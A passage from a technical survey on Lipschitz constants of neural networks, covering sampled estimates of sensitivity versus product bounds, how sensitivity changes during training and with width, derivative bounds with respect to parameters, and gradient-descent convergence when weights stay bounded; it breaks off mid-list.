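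Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity*, also use the sampled maximum, which is a lower bound, but try to raise it by sampling where steep slopes are likely. Their algorithm divides the input region into boxes and draws each new sample from the box with the highest index. A box's index is the largest norm found there plus a bonus, which is larger for boxes with few samples and widely varying norms. At longer and longer intervals, the algorithm splits the box with the highest index in two.

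The estimate is guaranteed to converge to the true constant as the number of samples grows, and the method is asymptotically optimal within a certain class of sampling schemes. However, the analysis does not give a number of samples sufficient for a chosen accuracy. Such a number would be hard to give without further assumptions about the network, because Goodfellow's ramps can be made as narrow as one likes.

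On small networks, 50,000 samples gave estimates of the Lipschitz constant close to the exact values from LipMIP. Within a minute, sampling could handle networks with 11 hidden layers of 64 neurons, while LipMIP could handle three such layers. For one larger MNIST network, LipSDP's upper bound was at least 356% above the sampled value. Nazarov and colleagues take this as evidence that LipSDP is very loose, but the exact constant of that network is unknown, so some of the gap may come from steep points that the sampling missed.

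### Sensitivity grows during training

Khromov and Singh followed both ends of their bracket through training. They used ReLU networks with one hidden layer and MNIST1D, a dataset of 4,000 training examples with 40 inputs each. Averaged over four runs, the estimates grew by these factors:

| Hidden neurons | Largest sampled norm | Product bound |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 63 | 66 |
| 65,536 | 40 | 10 |

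To check the lower estimate, they computed Jacobians at about a million more points, including test examples and weighted averages of pairs of examples. The resulting maximum was much closer to the original lower estimate than to the product bound.

Growth slowed later in training but did not stop. During this period, the sampled value for the narrower network rose roughly in proportion to the number of epochs (passes through the training data) raised to the power 0.46, so doubling the training time increased it by about 38%.

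On ImageNet, the sampled value of ResNet50 also rose during training, but the product bound was too loose to be informative. The bound was about 10²⁷ before training began, and the gap between the two estimates reached about 40 orders of magnitude. The fitted trends imply that from epoch 60 to epoch 90, the sampled value rose by about 22% and the product bound grew by a factor of about 19.

Sensitivity should grow somewhat during training, because a new network has small random weights and computes an almost constant function, which cannot separate the classes. With cross-entropy loss, training also tends to keep increasing the weights after the network classifies every example correctly, since larger score differences reduce the loss further. But this cannot fully explain the growth, because sensitivity also grew under squared loss, which gives the outputs fixed targets.

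The Adam optimizer produced much larger estimates than plain stochastic gradient descent. Stronger weight decay and dropout, two common forms of regularization, reduced the sampled value, while each doubling of the training set raised it by about 29%.

### The peak at the interpolation threshold

A wider network can represent steeper functions, but trained networks do not simply become more sensitive with width. Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and varied the base width, the number of channels in the first layer. One training run at each width gave:

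| Base width | 5 | 7 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sampled norm | 148 | 634 | 756 | 172 | 124 | 106 |

At a base width between 11 and 12, the networks have about as many weights as there are training images (50,000). This is roughly the interpolation threshold, where a network becomes large enough to fit all its training data. A common explanation for the peak is that a network at the threshold can fit every training point only if its output changes sharply between points. A larger network can fit the same points in many ways, and training tends to find a smooth fit.

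The pattern did not depend on the exact test points. When Khromov and Singh moved each image by up to 0.5 with an adversarial attack and recomputed the Jacobians, no value in the table changed by more than 6%.

Matteo Gamba, Hossein Azizpour and Mårten Björkman independently found the same peak in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*. They trained convolutional networks and ResNet18s at base widths from 1 to 64, on CIFAR-10 with up to 20% of the training labels changed at random. To isolate the effect of width, they kept the learning rate fixed after a short warm-up and used no weight decay or batch normalization. They trained the convolutional networks for 500 epochs with three random seeds and the ResNets for 4,000 epochs with five seeds.

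Sensitivity and test error both peaked near the smallest base width that could fit every training label, which was 14 for the convolutional networks and 5 for the ResNets. Gamba and colleagues measured sensitivity as the root mean square of the Jacobian norms at the training images, which they call the "empirical Lipschitz constant". This describes typical sensitivity and can be well below the largest sampled norm. The product bound followed the same pattern, as did the root mean square on test images and on random noise.

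Training time affected sensitivity most in networks near the threshold size. These networks took many epochs to fit the last labels, and their sensitivity kept rising during that time. Much larger networks fitted the data quickly, and their sensitivity then rose only slowly.

### Depth and label noise

Training can reverse the effect of depth on sensitivity. Khromov and Singh compared MNIST1D networks with one to five hidden layers of 64 neurons. Before training, deeper networks were less sensitive. According to the fitted trend, going from two hidden layers to four lowered the sampled value by a factor of almost 6. After training, the same change raised the sampled value by a factor of 4 and the product bound by a factor of 10. The trends are fitted to only four depths, but the reversal shows that sensitivity at initialization can be a poor predictor of sensitivity after training.

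To study label noise, they trained convolutional networks of 15 widths on CIFAR-10 with 0% to 100% of the labels shuffled, in steps of 10%. Each noisier dataset kept all the shuffled labels of the previous one, so the results differ only because of the added noise.

More label noise made a network more sensitive as long as it could still fit the labels. Once it couldn't, more noise made it less sensitive. This fall makes sense in the extreme case where labels of +1 and −1 are assigned by coin flips and the network is too small to memorize them. Its best prediction under squared loss is then 0 everywhere, which has Lipschitz constant 0. The width at which sensitivity peaked increased with noise. The widest networks fitted even fully random labels, and did so with less sensitivity than somewhat narrower ones.

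### What theory proves about width

Until recently, no theoretical result ruled out that sensitivity grows with width even before training. *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (2023) proved both kinds of bound for ReLU networks with random weights. Earlier work had given upper bounds on the constant and a lower bound on the gradient norm at a fixed input, which is also a lower bound on the constant. One of those upper bounds, which leaves out the final layer, doubles with every hidden layer, up to logarithmic factors. *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) extended the analysis from the Euclidean norm to all ℓᵖ norms.

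Evangelidis and Krahmer (2026) report in *Width Independent Bounds for the Local Lipschitz Constant of Deep Neural Networks* that earlier upper bounds on the local Lipschitz constant grow with the logarithm of the width and hold only for ReLU networks at random initialization. A bound proportional to the logarithm doubles when the width rises from 1,000 to a million. They prove a bound for finite-width networks with smooth activations that does not grow with width. This bound holds at random initialization and throughout lazy training, in which the weights move so little that the network stays close to its linear approximation in the weights.

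The lazy-training part probably does not describe the networks that Khromov and Singh measured. One of their MNIST1D networks had 65,536 hidden neurons, yet its sampled value grew 40-fold during training, so the network ended far from where it started. It also used ReLU, which is not smooth. *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* leaves bounds for trained ReLU networks to future work.

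### Gradient noise and the product bound

How the Lipschitz constant changes during ordinary training is still an open problem, according to Luo and colleagues. In *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, Luo (2025) instead models the product bound, which is more tractable. Stochastic gradient descent estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples, so every step combines the average gradient with random noise. Luo treats training as a continuous random process and derives how the spectral norm of each weight matrix changes.

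Three effects change the spectral norm during training. The average gradient raises or lowers it, depending on the loss. The noise pushes it up or down at random, and these pushes cancel on average. The noise also raises the norm systematically, because the spectral norm is a convex function of the matrix. For example, a matrix with 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has norm 3, and changing one of the zeros to either 0.4 or −0.4 raises the norm to 3.03.

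The logarithm of the product bound is the sum of the logarithms of the layer norms, so the effects add up across layers. Near the end of training, the average gradient is close to zero but the noise may persist, so little counteracts the upward drift. Luo's analysis therefore predicts that the bound grows without limit near convergence. Larger batches weaken this drift by making the gradient estimates less noisy.

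These results describe the bound, not the true constant, and the two can grow at different rates. In Khromov and Singh's measurements, the product bound of ResNet50 grew much faster than the sampled value late in training. For the MNIST1D network with 65,536 hidden neurons, the bound grew only a quarter as much as the sampled value over all of training.

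## How fast can a network's output and gradient change with its parameters?

A ReLU network is piecewise linear in its input but piecewise polynomial in its weights. For example, doubling every weight of a three-layer ReLU network without biases multiplies its output by 8. Because the output grows faster than the weights, no single Lipschitz constant with respect to the weights can hold for all weight values.

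The chain rule shows where the growth comes from. Take a network with k hidden layers and therefore k + 1 weight matrices, V₀ to V_k. Let h₀ be the input and hⱼ the output of hidden layer j, each with a 1 appended so that the matrices can include the biases. The network's output is V_k h_k, and its derivative with respect to the matrix Vⱼ has norm

‖V_k D_k V_{k−1} ⋯ Vⱼ₊₁ Dⱼ₊₁‖ · ‖hⱼ‖,

where the D's again hold the slopes of the activations. All the later matrices appear in the first factor, and all the earlier ones affect hⱼ. The derivative with respect to the input also contains the weights, but there they are fixed numbers.

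### A bound built up layer by layer

*Local Lipschitz Bounds of Deep Neural Networks* (Herrera, Krach and Teichmann, 2020, revised 2023) bounds how fast a network's output and gradient can change with its parameters. The bounds hold when the weights stay in a region of size B and the activations are smooth functions with bounded outputs and derivatives, such as tanh or the sigmoid.

The argument compares two settings of the weights. If a layer has matrix V and input h under one setting, and V′ and h′ under the other, then

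Vh − V′h′ = V(h − h′) + (V − V′)h′.

The first term is the change that arrives from earlier layers, stretched by the current matrix. The second is the change in the current matrix, multiplied by the layer's input. In simplified notation, let B bound the norm of each matrix, H the length of each layer's input and s the slope of the activation. If Lⱼ is the parameter-side constant of hⱼ, the next layer's constant is at most

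Lⱼ₊₁ = s(B Lⱼ + H), starting from L₀ = 0.

The output layer has no activation, so its step omits s. The whole network's constant is then at most

H(1 + sB + (sB)² + … + (sB)ᵏ).

If s = 1, H = 1 and the network has ten hidden layers, the bound is 2,047 for B = 2, and each further layer roughly doubles it. For B = 0.5, the bound stays below 2 at any depth. The assumption of bounded activations matters because it makes H independent of the weights. With an unbounded activation such as ReLU, the layer outputs can also grow with each weight matrix.

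### Why no bound holds for all weights

Herrera, Krach and Teichmann also derive lower bounds and use them to prove that no global upper bound exists. A tanh network with one input, one output and three hidden layers of 40 neurons illustrates why. If every weight is 1 and the biases and input are all 0, every neuron receives 0, where tanh has slope 1.

A change to the bias of one neuron in the first hidden layer reaches the output along 40 × 40 paths, each of which multiplies it by 1, so the derivative of the output with respect to that bias is 1,600. There are 40 such biases, and the Euclidean norm of their derivatives is 1,600 × √40 = 40^2.5, or about 10,000. The network's Lipschitz constant with respect to its parameters is at least this large on any region that contains these weights in its interior.

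If every weight is c instead of 1, the norm becomes c³ × 40^2.5, because each path crosses three weights after the changed bias. The norm grows without limit as c does, even though tanh is bounded and its slope never exceeds 1. A bound on sensitivity to the parameters therefore requires a limit on the size of the weights.

Herrera, Krach and Teichmann's upper and lower bounds both grow exponentially with depth, but they are far apart. Some of the looseness in such a bound depends on how one measures the weights. In the 40-neuron example, with input 0 and all weights and biases at most 1 in absolute value, a recursion that uses the largest possible spectral norm of each matrix gives about 11,800, only 17% above the value that the biases alone produce.

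Even a tight bound for the region can be far too high for typical weights. At c = 1/√40, or about 0.16, the lower bound falls to 40. Random weights of that typical size with mixed signs give 40 × 40 matrices with a spectral norm of about 2, while equal weights would give 6.3. With the random weights, the same derivative is at most about 4. It reaches the extreme value only when the contributions from all paths add up instead of partly cancelling.

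### How fast the gradient can change

The recursion for the gradient follows the same pattern but has more terms. The derivative with respect to one weight matrix is a product of later weights, activation slopes and a layer input. Any of these factors can change when the parameters change, so the bound adds up the effect of changing each one while holding the others at their largest possible size. The second derivative of the activation determines how fast the slopes change, so the activations must be smooth.

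With one hidden neuron and f = w₁ tanh(w₀x), the second derivatives are:

- w₁x² tanh″(w₀x), for w₀ twice;
- x tanh′(w₀x), for w₀ and w₁ together;
- 0, for w₁ twice.

The first comes from the curvature of tanh. The second comes from multiplying the two weights, so it would remain even if tanh were replaced by a linear function.

Training needs a bound for the loss, not just the network. If the network's output has parameter-side constant L and its Jacobian with respect to the parameters has constant K, the rule for composed functions gives a smoothness constant for the loss. For cross-entropy, whose gradient with respect to the scores has length at most √2 and Lipschitz constant 1/2, the result is

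½L² + √2 K.

With L = 10 and K = 100, this is about 191. Herrera, Krach and Teichmann use such constants to choose step sizes and derive convergence rates. They also extend their bounds to continuously deep networks, where a differential equation replaces the sequence of layers.

### ReLU and the jumps in its gradient

With ReLU, the output's rate of change is still bounded within a bounded region, because ReLU's slope never exceeds 1. But there is no general bound on how fast the gradient changes, because it can jump where a neuron switches on or off.

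These jumps are common in the space of weights. Each pair of a training example and a first-layer neuron has a surface of weights where the neuron's input is exactly 0 and the neuron switches on or off. With 1,000 first-layer neurons and 50,000 examples, there are 50 million such surfaces. A path of ordinary length through the weights may cross many of them.

Dereich, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical analysis of the gradients in deep learning*, work out what PyTorch and TensorFlow compute as the gradient where the loss is not differentiable. Both libraries use the left derivative of ReLU, which is 0 at the corner, and apply the chain rule. Dereich and colleagues prove that the result is the limit of the true gradients for suitable smooth functions that approach ReLU. It also equals the true gradient on every open set of weights where the loss is continuously differentiable. The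 computed gradient is therefore well defined everywhere, but it can still jump as the weights change.

The expected loss on new data averages over the full data distribution, which can remove some of the gradient jumps in the training loss. Suppose x is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the loss is the average of relu(x − t), where t is the parameter. The derivative with respect to t is minus the share of inputs above t. For n training examples, this is a staircase with steps of height 1/n. For the full distribution, it is −(1 − t) for t between 0 and 1, which has Lipschitz constant 1.

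### A distance that ignores rescaling

Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor can move a ReLU network's parameters a long way without changing its function. Any bound based on the ordinary distance between parameters still allows a large change in the output.

Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, compare networks by their paths instead. A path runs from an input, or from a neuron's bias, to an output. Its value is the product of the weights along it, with the bias as the first factor if the path starts there. If no parameter has opposite signs in the two networks, the sum of the absolute differences between their outputs is at most

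max(‖x‖∞, 1) × the sum of the absolute differences between their path values,

where ‖x‖∞ is the largest absolute value of any input coordinate.

Consider v relu(ux) with (u, v) equal to (1, 1) in one network and (1,000, 0.001) in the other. Both have the path value 1, so the bound correctly gives a difference of 0. An earlier bound allows the output to change by up to

(W‖x‖∞ + 1) W L² R^(L−1)

times the largest change in any weight, for L layers of width at most W whose matrices have norm at most R. With x = 1, it gives a difference of about 8 million for these two identical functions.

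The condition on signs is necessary. If u and v are both −1, the path value is still 1, but the network computes −relu(−x). At x = 1 this gives 0, while the original network gives 1.

The path bound holds for weights of any size because the products of weights are now part of the distance. Converting it back to a bound in terms of the largest weight change brings the bounded region back. When the absolute weights in each matrix row add up to at most R, where R is at least 1, Gonon and colleagues obtain the factor

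max(‖x‖∞, 1) L W² R^(L−1).

For a network with 40 inputs, three hidden layers of 40 neurons and 40 outputs, with all weights and inputs equal to 1, the bound is about 410 million, while the earlier formula gives 1.7 billion. The lower figure matches the network's actual rate of change when all weights shift together, so for some weights this rate does grow exponentially with depth.

Gonon and colleagues pruned ResNet18 by removing the weights with the smallest total path values. Removing a weight never reverses a sign, so the theorem applies. They then reset the remaining weights to their values from early in training and retrained the network. With 10% to 80% of the weights removed, test accuracy matched that of the usual method, which removes the smallest weights. Randomly rescaling neurons before pruning changed which weights the usual method removed and sharply reduced its accuracy, but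 did not change which weights the path method removed. The path bound covers networks with skip connections and pooling, but not attention.

### Closed-form bounds on first and second derivatives

For smooth activations, *Bounds on Deep Neural Network Partial Derivatives with Respect to Parameters* (2025) replaces the recursions with explicit polynomials. The paper aims to supply constants for control systems that adjust a network while a machine is running. Many earlier stability proofs in that field assumed such constants were known but gave no formulas for them.

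*System Identification and Control Using Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks without Persistent Excitation* (Hart, Patil and colleagues, 2025) lets the activation's output grow linearly, with ‖φ(y)‖ ≤ a₁‖y‖ + a₀, rather than requiring it to be bounded. The activation's first derivative must be at most b₀ and its second at most c₀. Swish and tanh both meet these conditions, but ReLU does not, because it has no second derivative at zero.

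Let θ̄ bound the length of the vector of all weights and biases. No single matrix can then have norm above θ̄, and the chain-rule formula gives

‖∂f/∂Vⱼ‖ ≤ (b₀θ̄)^(k−j) ‖hⱼ‖, where ‖hⱼ‖ ≤ a₀ + a₁θ̄‖hⱼ₋₁‖ for j ≥ 1.

Here j runs from 0 to k, so the matrix next to the input has k factors of b₀θ̄ and the output matrix has none. Substituting the second inequality repeatedly gives a polynomial in θ̄ that is linear in the length of h₀, the input with a 1 appended.

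Such a bound is simple but somewhat loose. The matrices have a combined length of θ̄, so they can't all have norm θ̄. The product of k of their norms is largest when the norms are equal, at (θ̄/√k)ᵏ. Using θ̄ for each norm overestimates this maximum by a factor of k^(k/2), which is about 5 for three hidden layers and 100,000 for ten.

The second-derivative bound is quadratic in the size of the input, for the same reason that x² appeared in the one-neuron example. It also grows faster with depth than the first-derivative bound. Suppose a chain has ten hidden neurons, one per layer, and all its weights, including the output weight, are at most 2. Let x, b₀ and c₀ be 1. The derivative with respect to the first weight is then at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The second derivative with respect to that weight has one term for each neuron's curvature, and these terms add up to at most 2¹⁰ + 2¹¹ + … + 2¹⁹, or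 about a million.

The bound in the printed second-derivative lemma may be too low when weights are small. Differentiating with respect to a matrix removes that matrix from the product, but one term of the bound still includes its norm. For example, the mixed second derivative of w₁w₀x with respect to w₁ and w₀ is x, so a bound of |w₁x| would be too low whenever |w₁| is below 1. The printed bound holds if θ̄ and b₀ are both at least 1.

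### The error of a linear approximation

With a bound on second derivatives, one can limit how far a network departs from its linear approximation in the weights. If θ̂ is the current setting and θ* another one, Taylor's theorem gives

f(x, θ*) = f(x, θ̂) + J(x, θ̂)(θ* − θ̂) + R,

where J is the Jacobian with respect to the parameters. The remainder R satisfies ‖R‖ ≤ ρ₀‖θ* − θ̂‖², where ρ₀ is half the largest second derivative (measured as a norm) in the region. The region has to be convex, so that the segment between the two settings lies inside it. In the bound that Hart and colleagues use, ρ₀ is a quadratic polynomial in the length of the input.

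In the earlier example f = w₁ tanh(w₀x), let x = 2 and both weights be at most 1 in absolute value. The second derivative of tanh never exceeds 0.77 in absolute value, which makes ρ₀ about 2.03. Starting from w₀ = 0.5 and w₁ = 1, raising w₀ by 0.1 gives a linear prediction of 0.846 and a true output of 0.834, so the error is 0.012, within the bound of 0.020. Raising w₀ by 0.2 instead gives an error of 0.044 and a bound of 0.081.

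*Lyapunov-Based Physics-Informed Deep Neural Networks with Skew Symmetry Considerations* (2025) simplifies the bound on the remainder further. Two weight vectors with norm at most θ̄ can't be more than 2θ̄ apart, so ‖R‖ is at most 4ρ₀θ̄². This removes the unknown distance from the formula, but the bound no longer shrinks as the current weights approach the target.

### Keeping a controller's weights in the region

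Hart and colleagues study machines whose motion depends on an unknown function of position and velocity. A controller must make the machine follow a planned path while a network learns that function. The controller subtracts the network's current estimate of the unknown force and adds a feedback correction for the tracking error. The network's weights change continuously, based on both current and stored measurements.

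The proof that this works uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like, nonnegative measure of the errors. If this function decreases whenever the errors are large, the errors stay bounded. The linear part of the Taylor expansion moves the weights toward their target, but the remainder can move them away.

For the simpler task of learning a function from measurements, let E be the distance between the current weights and their target. The proof shows that the combined effect pulls the weights closer if E is small enough and disturbances are negligible. With λ for the strength of the pull, λ_d for the desired rate of convergence and γ for the learning gain, the condition for a single stored measurement is

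λ > λ_d + ½γρ²E₀²,

where E₀ is the distance at the start. The constant ρ is the bound on the first derivative times the bound on the remainder, so looseness in either one carries over.

Suppose λ − λ_d = 1 and γ = 2, so the condition becomes E₀ < 1/ρ. In the one-neuron example, the first derivative is at most √5 and ρ is about 4.5, so the weights may start up to 0.22 from their target. For the chain of ten neurons, the bounds for the first weight alone make ρ about 500 million, so that weight would have to start within about two billionths of its target.

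The bounds apply only while the weights stay in the chosen region. Hart and colleagues enforce this with a projection operator, which changes any update that would move the weights outside it. The target is then the best set of weights inside the region, which may not be the best overall. Networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs, but no known formula gives how large the weights must be for a desired accuracy. A region small enough to keep the constants low may therefore exclude every accurate network.

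They also add a penalty σ‖θ‖² to the squared error. If σ is large enough, the penalty outweighs the curvature of the network and makes the loss convex throughout the region. In the one-neuron example, if prediction errors never exceed 1, guaranteeing this with the second-derivative bound requires σ of about 4.1. The penalty on a weight vector of length 1 would then be 4.1, more than four times the largest possible squared error. Hart and colleagues warn that such a strong penalty obscures the data and leads to a poor fit.

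In simulations, the new method approximated the unknown function 40.5% to 73.6% better than the baseline, with similar tracking error and control effort. At points away from the path the machine had followed, the improvement was 58.88% in one test and 74.75% in another. These figures measure the controller's performance, not the tightness of the derivative bounds. In the proofs, the coefficients of ρ₀ are unspecified constants.

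### Small curvature near the start in wide networks

Worst-case constants grow with width, but curvature near a typical starting point can shrink. *Transition to Linearity of General Neural Networks with Directed Acyclic Graph Architecture* proves that, within a ball of fixed radius, the norm of the network's Hessian with respect to the weights goes to zero as the width goes to infinity. The result covers networks with irregular connections if the number of inputs to each neuron grows no faster than a polynomial in the width.

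A network with one hidden layer shows why:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵢ vᵢ tanh(wᵢx), with m neurons and every vᵢ starting at 1 or −1.

Each second derivative involves the weights of a single neuron and has a factor of 1/√m. In a ball of radius 1 around the initial weights, no vᵢ exceeds 2 in absolute value, so for x = 1 the norm of the Hessian is at most 2.54/√m. This bound is about 0.25 for 100 neurons and 0.025 for 10,000. The norm of the gradient does not shrink this way, because all m neurons make small contributions to it. The network is therefore almost linear in its weights throughout the ball.

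The ball is small compared with the weights. With 10,000 neurons, the vector of output weights alone has length 100, so a radius of 1 lets it change by at most 1% of that length. Outside the ball, the weights can grow and reinforce one another, and the curvature can again be large.

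## Does the theory of gradient descent need the parameters to stay bounded?

The standard proof that gradient descent converges requires a finite smoothness constant. A deep network's loss generally has one only on a bounded region of weights, so many analyses assume that the weights stay in such a region throughout training. Newer analyses do not need this assumption, but the convergence rates they prove are much slower.

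### The descent lemma

Let Φ be the training loss, and suppose it has smoothness constant β on a convex region. If the gradient at the current weights has length G, a step of size η moves the weights by a distance ηG in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. With a constant gradient, the loss would fall by ηG². But after a fraction t of the step, the gradient may have changed by up to β · tηG. Adding up this effect over the whole step gives the descent lemma:

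Φ(after) ≤ Φ(before) − ηG² + ½βη²G².

The loss therefore falls whenever η is below 2/β and the gradient is not zero. The guaranteed decrease is largest at η = 1/β, where it is G²/(2β).

The lemma also gives a rate of convergence. If the loss starts at Φ₁ and can never go below Φ*, the decreases over n steps add up to at most Φ₁ − Φ*. At least one of the n gradients must then satisfy

G² ≤ 2β(Φ₁ − Φ*)/n.

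The smallest gradient norm so far thus shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, and the number of steps needed for a given accuracy is proportional to β. But a small gradient doesn't guarantee a low loss, because the gradient is also zero at saddle points and poor local minima.

### A loss with two weights

A linear network with one hidden neuron, trained to output 1 when its input is 1, has the squared loss Φ = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². Its second derivatives are w₂² with respect to w₁, w₁² with respect to w₂, and 2w₁w₂ − 1 with respect to both. If neither weight exceeds B in absolute value, the Hessian's norm is at most 3B² + 1, which it reaches at w₁ = B, w₂ = −B. The smoothness constant is therefore 13 for B = 2 and 301 for B = 10, and there is no global constant because it grows without limit as B increases.

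If the loss starts at 0.5, the lemma guarantees that gradient descent reaches a gradient norm of at most 0.1 within 1,300 steps on the smaller box and 30,100 on the larger one. Both figures assume that the weights stay in the box.

This assumption makes the argument circular, because the step size 1/β depends on the region, and whether the weights stay in the region depends on the step size. Starting from (2, 0) with B = 2 and a step size of 1/13, the first step leads to (2, 0.154). The second raises w₁ to 2.008, which is outside the box, so the constant 13 may no longer hold. A larger box has a larger β and so requires a smaller step size. This changes the path of the weights, and one has to check that the new path stays in the larger box.

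A falling loss does not guarantee that the parameters stay bounded. The loss is zero at (t, 1/t) for every positive t, so it can be low even when a weight is arbitrarily large.

In this example, a special property of the loss avoids the circular argument. Each step multiplies w₁² − w₂² by 1 − η²(w₁w₂ − 1)², so with moderate steps this difference never grows in absolute value. From (2, 0) it stays at or below 4. As long as the loss does not rise above 0.5, w₁w₂ also stays between 0 and 2. Together, these limits keep both weights below 2.2, where β is less than 16. To leave this box, the weights would first have to break one of the limits, which the lemma rules out for a step size of 1/16.

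Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025), in *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, use a similar property of deeper networks. If the layers of a linear or ReLU network start with equal norms, gradient descent with infinitely small steps keeps those norms equal. This prevents one layer from growing while another shrinks, but all layers can still grow together.

### Does convergence keep the weights bounded?

Herrera, Krach and Teichmann consider it natural to assume that the parameters stay in a bounded region, arguing that when neural networks work well, the loss converges numerically to a stationary point.

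A loss can converge while the weights keep growing. For example, running gradient descent with step size 1 on the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−w)), where w is a single weight, brings w to about 7 after 1,000 steps and 14 after a million. The loss and its gradient approach zero, but w grows without bound. This loss has smoothness constant 1/4 everywhere, so the descent lemma still applies. In a deeper network, growing weights can raise the curvature.

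A classical theorem states that every limit point of gradient descent is a stationary point. Sun (2019), in *Optimization for deep learning*, points out that the weights could still diverge to infinity. There would then be no limit point, and the theorem would be trivially true, which Sun compares to the claim that every dragon on earth is green.

In *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness*, Mu and Klabjan (2026) trained a two-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs, and the norm of its weights apparently kept growing after the loss had settled.

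Any finite run keeps the weights within some bound, but choosing a step size from the lemma requires knowing that bound before training. Even if the weights converge, one learns how large they became only afterward. Sun suggests that practitioners may be satisfied with the claim that gradient descent with a proper constant step size converges if the weights stay bounded throughout training, but sees no simple way to close the gap for a rigorous proof.

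### Ways to keep the weights bounded

One way to keep the parameters bounded is projection, as in Hart and colleagues' controllers. For a box, projection clips each weight to the range from −B to B, as in the original Wasserstein GAN, a method for training image generators. But the best point in the region may lie on its edge, at a point where the gradient is not zero. In the two-weight example with B = 0.5, the lowest loss is 0.28, at (0.5, 0.5), where the gradient has length 0.53.

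Clipping the gradient instead of the weights limits only the length of each step, so a thousand steps of length 0.1 can still move the weights by 100.

Regularization adds a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, where θ is the vector of all weights. If the original loss is never negative and the total never rises above its starting value Φ₁, the weights satisfy

‖θ‖ ≤ √(2Φ₁/λ).

This avoids the circularity because the starting loss determines the region in advance. For Φ₁ = 0.5 and λ = 0.01, the radius is 10 and the two-weight example has a smoothness constant of about 151. For λ = 0.0001, the radius is 100 and the constant is about 15,000. A stronger penalty lowers the constant but changes the solution. In the example, the best value of w₁w₂ is 1 − λ instead of 1.

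Liang, Sun and Srikant (2021), in *Achieving Small Test Error in Mildly Overparameterized Neural Networks*, use such a penalty for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They note that it keeps the weights from diverging under any algorithm that keeps lowering the loss. The penalty does not provide a step size, because the gradient of a ReLU network can jump even when the weights are bounded.

Very wide networks need no projection or penalty if their weights stay close to where they started. Suppose G² is at least 2μΦ throughout a ball around the initial weights, for some positive μ. With very small steps, the weights then travel at most √(2Φ₁/μ) before the loss reaches zero, so they stay inside the ball if its radius is larger than this. In a sufficiently wide network, the gradients of the outputs change so little within the ball that the lower bound on G² holds throughout it if it holds at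 the initial weights.

Analyses based on the neural tangent kernel generally use this kind of argument. The kernel describes a wide network's linear approximation around its initial weights. Wang (2026), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*, notes that the width these analyses require is typically a high-order polynomial in the number of training examples, and that the step size usually shrinks in proportion to the width. The network also behaves almost like a linear model, so these proofs do not cover training where the network learns new features.

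### Rates from explicit bounds

Herrera and colleagues use their own derivative bounds in the descent lemma. If the weights stay in a bounded region and the step size is 1/β, gradient descent achieves the rate given above. Their bound on β grows exponentially with depth, so the number of steps that guarantees a given accuracy does too.

For tanh layers of 40 neurons with weights up to 1, the simplified upper bound on how fast the network's gradient can change grows by a factor of √2 × 40⁵, or about 145 million, with each additional layer. The lower bound grows by a factor of only 40 per layer.

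One experiment varied the depth of MNIST classifiers with 40 neurons per hidden layer, clipping all weights to between -1 and 1. The optimizer was AdaGrad, which takes smaller steps as past gradients accumulate. The number of epochs before the gradient norm fell below 0.08 grew roughly exponentially with the number of layers.

This trend is consistent with the theory, but the experiment used a fixed learning rate of 0.01, not step sizes calculated from the bounds. Herrera and colleagues acknowledge that their constants are very large for many deep networks and often unreasonable for setting step sizes in practice. They recommend using the bounds for theoretical analysis instead.

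For stochastic gradient descent, where each gradient Gⱼ comes from a small batch of examples, they use the step size

ηⱼ = 1 / √(4β² + ε + ‖G₁‖² + … + ‖Gⱼ₋₁‖²),

where ε is a small positive number. They state that the expected value of the smallest gradient norm after n steps is at most C/√n. However, C itself depends on n and grows like n^(1/4), apart from a logarithmic factor. The actual rate is therefore about n^(−1/4), which matches the rate they cite for a related version of AdaGrad. Reducing the bound by a factor of 10 takes about 10,000 times as many steps, whereas a true 1/√n rate would take only 100 times as many.

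### How far can the weights travel?

Boundedness does not have to be an assumption if the goal is only to reach a gradient of length ε. With a step size of 1/β, each step lowers the loss by at least half its length times G. While G is above ε, every unit of distance therefore lowers the loss by at least ε/2. If the loss cannot be negative, the weights can travel at most

2Φ₁/ε

before the gradient falls to ε. One can therefore calculate β for a ball of this radius around the starting point and use 1/β as the step size. The weights can't leave the ball before they reach the goal.

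But the ball may be very large. For Φ₁ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, its radius is 100. In the two-weight example, β is then about 15,000 if training starts near the origin. In a ten-layer network, β can grow like the 18th power of the radius, which here is 10³⁶.

Wang's theorem, from June 2026, uses a condition that can make the ball smaller. Let θ* be a stationary point. At every point θ of a ball around θ* where the gradient is longer than ε, the condition requires

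∇Φ(θ) · (θ − θ*) ≥ −ρG².

If the loss is convex in the ball, ρ can be zero, because the direction of descent never points away from θ*. A positive ρ allows steps away from θ*, but limits their effect in proportion to G². Since the descent lemma lowers the loss in proportion to ηG², the starting loss limits how much all these steps can add up to. Wang proves that the weights stay within a distance R of θ* until the gradient falls to ε, where

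R² = ‖θ₀ − θ*‖² + (4ρ + 2)Φ₁/δ.

Here θ₀ is the starting point, and the step size is at most 1 and at most (2 − δ)/β for some δ between 0 and 2. The formula applies if 4ρ + 2 is positive; otherwise R is the starting distance.

Every loss with a continuous gradient satisfies the condition for some ρ no larger than R/ε. With that value, R again grows like Φ₁/ε, and is about 200 when Φ₁ = 0.5, ε = 0.01, δ = 1 and the starting distance is 1. The formula for β also adds the largest gradient in the ball to the radius, so the guaranteed step size can be much smaller still. The theorem proves that the weights stay bounded, but it gives a practical step size only if ρ is small.

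The theorem covers many architectures, including transformers that normalize the input of each block. It has several other requirements, however:

- Training uses squared error and the gradient over all the data.
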